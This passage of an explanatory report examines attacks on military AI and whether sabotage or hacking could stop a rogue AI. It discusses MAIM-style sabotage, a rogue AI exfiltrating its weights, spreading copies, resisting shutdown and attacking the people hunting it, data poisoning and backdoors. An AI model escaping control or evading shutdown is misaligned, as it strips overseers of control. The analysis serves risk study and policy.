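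RAND also found that an attack doesn't have to succeed to cause harm, because British defence becomes less credible if allies or enemies merely believe that Britain's military AI is vulnerable. Where command networks handle both conventional and nuclear forces, an attack on the conventional part could accidentally affect the nuclear part. The Atlantic Council thinks using AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, though it agrees that AI's speed and complexity leave more room for miscalculation.

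The two studies mostly answer different questions, so both could be largely right. Decoys, false data and break-ins are much older than AI. But the comparison with ordinary cyber risks holds less well for repairs, because a weakness that an AI system has learned is usually harder to remove than a programming error.

### Telling a malfunction from an attack

Both studies warn that it may be hard to tell an attack from an ordinary failure. Suppose a recogniser sorts 10,000 pictures a day and gets 1% of them wrong. It makes 100 mistakes on an average day, but if the mistakes are independent, this number typically varies by about

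√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

An enemy who causes five extra mistakes a day raises the average from 100 to 105, which nobody would notice from the total alone. Investigators might discover the attack if they had kept the pictures and saw that the five extra mistakes all involved the same painted mark. Even then, it could be hard to work out who was responsible.

This matters most in a crisis, when a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate. RAND recommends reviewing serious incidents to find their causes, sharing information with allies and agreeing on ways to communicate with adversaries. In cases like the Chinese ship, a review of the original inputs could also show whether anyone had planted false information.

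### Keeping one deceived model from causing a failed mission

In an invented example, a targeting system searches drone pictures for mobile missile launchers. The enemy paints a real launcher to hide it and builds a dummy to draw a missile. Each trick fools the camera software 60% of the time. A separate heat sensor is fooled only 10% of the time, because the enemy would have to hide the real launcher's heat and put a convincing heater in the dummy. If the two sensors fail independently, how often each trick fools the whole system depends on how the owner combines the sensors.

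| What counts as a launcher | Dummy accepted as real | Real launcher missed |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects it | 60% | 60% |
| Both sensors detect it | 6% | 64% |
| Either sensor detects it | 64% | 6% |

A second sensor can therefore make things worse if the owner uses the wrong rule. It is better to use different rules for searching and firing. A person should take a look if either sensor detects something, but nobody should fire until both sensors agree or a further check has settled the disagreement.

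The dummy still fools both sensors 6% of the time. If a person checks the original pictures and heat readings and catches 80% of these cases, the chance that this error leads to firing at the dummy falls to 1.2%. If the person reads only a summary written by the software and catches 10%, the chance is 5.4%. A human check helps most when the person can see evidence that the model hasn't interpreted. In the ship case, the analyst passed the error on, and other officials caught it after examining the underlying intelligence.

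Such checks take time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Air Force Times. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours of work, or 14 people working continuously for a day. A large military can spare that many people, though it may not be able to delay an urgent strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an optional US procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strikes on Iran.

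The sensors in the example disagree 58% of the time, so the owner also needs a fallback. The crew could send another drone to look from a different angle, or search the video themselves if they suspect the software has been compromised. The Atlantic Council recommends rehearsing these backup methods, since people who always rely on the software may forget how to work without it.

These safeguards can prevent a strike on the wrong target, but the mission can still fail. If the second look takes 40 minutes and the real launcher leaves after 30, the enemy's disguise has worked. A drone in the last few seconds of an attack has even less time and may only be able to abort.

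### What secrecy hides

Outsiders rarely know which model a military system uses, how often it makes mistakes or what other sensors it has. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to Russian camouflage but wouldn't give details. In the ship case, CNN couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before forces began preparing to act on it.

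Both sides also have reasons to hide a successful attack. An attacker who announces it gives the victim a reason to retrain the model, and a victim who admits it reveals a weakness. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Claims of success also need caution, because armies may want to discourage their enemies and companies may want to sell a new weapon or a defence against one.

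## Could hacking stop an AI that resists being stopped?

People often use the popular argument as reassurance that somebody could hack an AI if it ever became dangerous. In that case, people would be the attackers and the AI or its owner would have to keep them out, so the poor record of AI defences seems like good news.

How hard the attack would be depends mostly on where the AI is. If it is still in training, the attackers have to ruin an unfinished project. If it runs in a single data centre, they have to shut down one site. If it has copied itself across many networks, they have to find and stop the copies faster than it makes new ones.

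### Sabotaging a project in training

The best-known plan of this kind is for governments to stop each other's AI projects. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that if a state came close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, rival states would sabotage the project, partly by cyberattack. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

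A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody else could resist, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. A small lead could then grow very quickly. The developers might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten their allies as well as their enemies.

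*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. MIRI would prefer to stop the development of advanced AI much earlier.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the plan's critics, argues that such projects are easy to attack for now. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and most laboratories have weak security.

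Sabotage can also be subtle. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes an analysis of malware that seems to have targeted engineering simulation programs from the mid-2000s. The analysts thought the malware could slow scientific research by adding small, consistent errors to calculations. Training an AI model is a very long calculation, so similar malware might damage a model without anyone noticing, though the analysis is not evidence that this has happened.

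### Backups and other objections

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good one. Suppose a saboteur gets in once every 30 days, and each attack sets the developers back ten days through lost work and repairs. They still make 20 days of progress in every 30, so a 100-day training run takes 150 days.

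Attacks on the hardware have a similar problem. Even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz undamaged, though they were all in one plant. AI hardware varies in type and is spread across many sites with different operators, who could switch machines off as soon as they noticed an attack. MIRI also describes war games in which teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly. There were few of these games, so they are weak evidence.

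Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly answer the point about backups. They reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may choose a less dangerous way to develop AI. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that a saboteur could also plant a backdoor, or just claim to have planted one, and the owner might then not dare to use the model for military purposes. Restoring a saved copy wouldn't remove that doubt unless the owner knew when the tampering began.

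The saboteur also has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and partly in secret. A country could get close to superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also objects that AI progress is hard to see. MIRI adds that the plan is partly circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they may not know whom to threaten, or when.

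Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This example is more relevant to the problem of unclear limits than to that of poor visibility, because a country would notice its power grid collapsing. They also argue that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. One critic thinks it might take only days or weeks, which would leave very little time to prepare an attack.

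A country that expects sabotage could bury its data centres or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would see this as a sign of hostile intent, and that it would take so much time and money that the country might lose its lead. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want laboratories not to adopt the highest level of security, so that rivals could use cyberattacks rather than missiles. But weaker security would also let spies steal the model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict.

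The most serious objection may be that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could escalate to nuclear war, so Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance instead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous with or without their plan, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would make a panicked attack less likely. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as diplomacy, but it doesn't make a cyberattack any more likely to stop the project.

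Delaney has put numbers on the whole chain of events. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

This is his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The inputs are personal judgements. The sabotage he considers includes missile and even nuclear strikes, so hacking alone is presumably less likely to cause that delay.

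### Shutting down one data centre

If a finished AI runs in one place, its owner can disconnect the network and cut the power, including the backup generators. Neither step requires finding a flaw in the model. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also suggests cutting power to a group of data centres or a region, if the authorities know which sites to target.

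Hacking would be more useful if the owner refused to act, or if the AI had taken control of the building's switches and locks. Intruders would then need to delete the weights and every backup, or keep the system disabled until someone could reach the equipment. An overload attack might gain them a few hours. Tricking the AI into a wrong answer would help only if the mistake gave them a way to shut it down.

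The people trying to stop the AI may have very little time before a copy gets out. A one-terabyte model could leave through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. RAND's top security level requires a limit on outgoing data, which could stretch this to days.

A copied file does nothing until a person or program runs it, and the largest models need several powerful GPUs. An escaped AI would therefore have to find suitable machines and use them unnoticed, which would give people another chance to catch it.

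### Hunting copies around the world

Vermeer mainly considers a much more extreme case. He uses "rogue AI" for a system that causes a loss of control, meaning it operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. The rogue AI in his paper has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It may also be able to survive without human maintenance. He looks only at options the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

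Two of them are AI tools. One is an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist called "digital vermin". These self-replicating programs would spread through the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest that competes with another species for food.

Digital vermin would work much like a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. If every copy starts one more in each round, the number doubles each time and reaches 2²⁰, or more than a million, after 20 rounds. The computer runs out of time and memory for anything else. Digital vermin would also have to spread to other computers and change themselves to suit each one.

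"Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it from every machine it had infected. Vermeer lists what each tool would need:

| Need | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Break into new systems and stay there | Break into new systems and stay there |
| Strength | Change fast enough to compete with the rogue AI | Disrupt, contain or delete an opponent that adapts |
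| Control | Ideally, a switch that stops them after the crisis | Stay under human control or reliably share human aims |

He thinks access is the easiest to achieve, because a rogue AI could have spread this far only if such hacking was possible. But the AI might have protected the machines it had taken over, for example by fixing the flaws it had used to get in.

It is less clear that vermin could win the competition for computing power. If a computer divides its time equally between one AI program and nine vermin, the AI gets a tenth. An AI that controls the operating system could give its own program priority or delete the vermin. Even if the vermin took 90% of the computing time on 10,000 servers, the AI would still have the equivalent of 1,000 servers. The owners of those machines would lose computing time too. An off switch for the vermin would limit this damage, but the AI might find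 and use it.

To beat a rogue AI that acts on its own, a hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Restrictions could keep it safe but make it too weak. Vermeer sees one important advantage for the hunter, since its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into.

Deleting copies only helps if it happens faster than copying. Suppose the number of copies grows by a share b each day, and hunters then delete a share r of them. The number changes each day by a factor of

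(1 + b)(1 − r)

Even a very effective attack can fail, as an example with invented rates shows. If the AI adds 50% more copies each day and the hunters then delete 30% of the total, the number of copies is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 each day, and the AI keeps spreading. If they delete 40%, the daily factor is 0.9, and 10,000 copies fall to less than one in about 88 days. But if the AI had hidden one copy on a disconnected disk and someone reconnected the disk, the AI could start again, and at 50% a day it would be back to 10,000 copies in 23 days.

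The other two options would do far more damage to people. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics, but buildings provide some shielding. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake those explosions for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet might slow the AI's spread but would not delete any copies. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks, emergency services and the people trying to coordinate a response.

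Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, even in combination. He thinks the AI tools have a better chance than the others, but they are highly speculative. He recommends preventing such a crisis and making plans with other countries in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise RAND has also run on the decisions involved. In four sessions, people playing senior US officials had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

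The paper is a preliminary analysis, and nobody has tested digital vermin or hunter/killer AI against a real rogue system. Vermeer also assumed an exceptionally capable opponent. An AI that still needed people to replace broken chips and keep power stations running would be much easier to defeat, because those people could stop supplying it.

### Would poisoning public data slow AI down?

Some people want to act long before a dangerous AI exists by spoiling the data that developers collect from the internet. *Mess AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes creating as much bad data as possible so that AI becomes too unreliable for long real-world tasks. The plan's main attraction is that small groups could carry it out on their own, whereas a pause in AI development needs nearly everyone to agree.

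The proposal relies on the idea that small faults matter more in long tasks. Suppose each step an AI takes has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off a planted fault. A chatbot that takes 100 steps has about a 0.1% chance of setting one off, while an agent that takes a million steps is almost certain to do so. But an agent can check its work and try again, so a fault doesn't necessarily ruin the task. The trigger for a planted backdoor might also never come up.

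A campaign called Poison Fountain, inspired by the 250-document study, started in 2026. It asks website owners to add links that feed poisoned data to the programs that collect text for AI developers, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The Register's anonymous source works for a major US technology company. Futurism repeats the source's claim that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, but this person seems to be the only source for it.

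The campaign's supporters have different aims. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one person saw it as a way to punish companies that take data without paying, and another as resistance to AI itself. A third doubted that developers would ever give up because of it. *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (AI Minor News Flash, April 2026) described a growing online community that wanted to supply a terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year. The site is small and its report is weak evidence, and the community's target doesn't show how much poison developers have collected.

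A terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is nearly as much as the entire training set of the largest model in the 250-document study. But that much text from a public campaign would be easy to notice. Developers could follow the same links, collect samples and train a filter to recognise them, or refuse data from the websites involved.

The poison reportedly includes computer code that looks correct but contains subtle errors. Developers can catch some of these by running the code and discarding whatever fails, but errors that appear only in unusual cases would be harder to find. Developers can also go back to older text, as *Mess AI* acknowledges. The post says an attacker could give new text a false date, but that wouldn't change the copies developers saved years ago.

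Filters do let unwanted material through. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reported finding propaganda linked to state interests in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of it. This makes it more plausible that a campaign could influence what models say, but it isn't evidence that one could stop developers from building more capable models. There seems to be no public evidence that Poison Fountain has done so.

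Ordinary users would probably suffer first. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is too soon for a new model to have been trained on the page, so the chatbots presumably found it through a web search. A false page about medicine could harm people in the same way without reducing the model's abilities. Poisoned training data might also hurt universities and small companies more than the leading laboratories, which can afford better filters and licensed data.

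Bad data could even make an AI more dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. One such model answered a question about philosophy by saying that AIs should enslave humans. A small amount of faulty code among trillions of good tokens might not have this effect, but people who poison data can't ensure that it damages only the abilities they fear. *Mess AI* acknowledges that poisoned data could make future AI harder to align with human wishes. It calls itself "not a very good idea" and argues only that nobody has a better one.

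Poisoning public data also works too slowly for an emergency. It can affect models that developers train later, but not the weights of an AI that is already running.

### Finding a flaw in time

People would have some advantages against a rogue AI. If its developers still had the original weights, researchers could study an exact copy and look for inputs that disable it. Identical copies would share the same weaknesses, so one successful attack might work on thousands of them. Developers could also plant a backdoor in advance that shuts the model down, though anyone else who learned the trigger could use it too.

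The researchers who beat KataGo had similar advantages, and they could also practise for as long as they liked against a program that didn't change. But a rogue AI might retrain itself, filter the messages it reads or rewrite the software around it, which would make the researchers' copy a less accurate guide to its behaviour. A prompt injection also has to reach the AI, which might stop reading messages from strangers.

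Time makes a huge difference. Suppose researchers have the same chance each day of finding a flaw that would stop the AI, and need m days on average. Their chance of finding one within t days is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If m, the average time people take to find the right flaw, is 30 days, they have a 95% chance of finding it within 90 days but less than a 10% chance within three days. So even if every AI has flaws, people could find the right one too late.

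Attackers would also need to reach nearly every copy of the AI at once. If an attack deleted 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 grew by 50% a day, there would be more than 10,000 again in 12 days. The survivors might be the copies that the attack couldn't reach or that had already fixed the flaw it exploited, so the same attack would probably be much less effective the second time.

The AI could attack the people trying to stop it. Their computers have flaws too, and so would any hunter/killer AI they built. If the AI broke into the researchers' network, it could learn which of its flaws they had found and fix it before they used it, or disrupt the communications they needed to attack all its copies at once. But each break-in might reveal a machine the AI was using.
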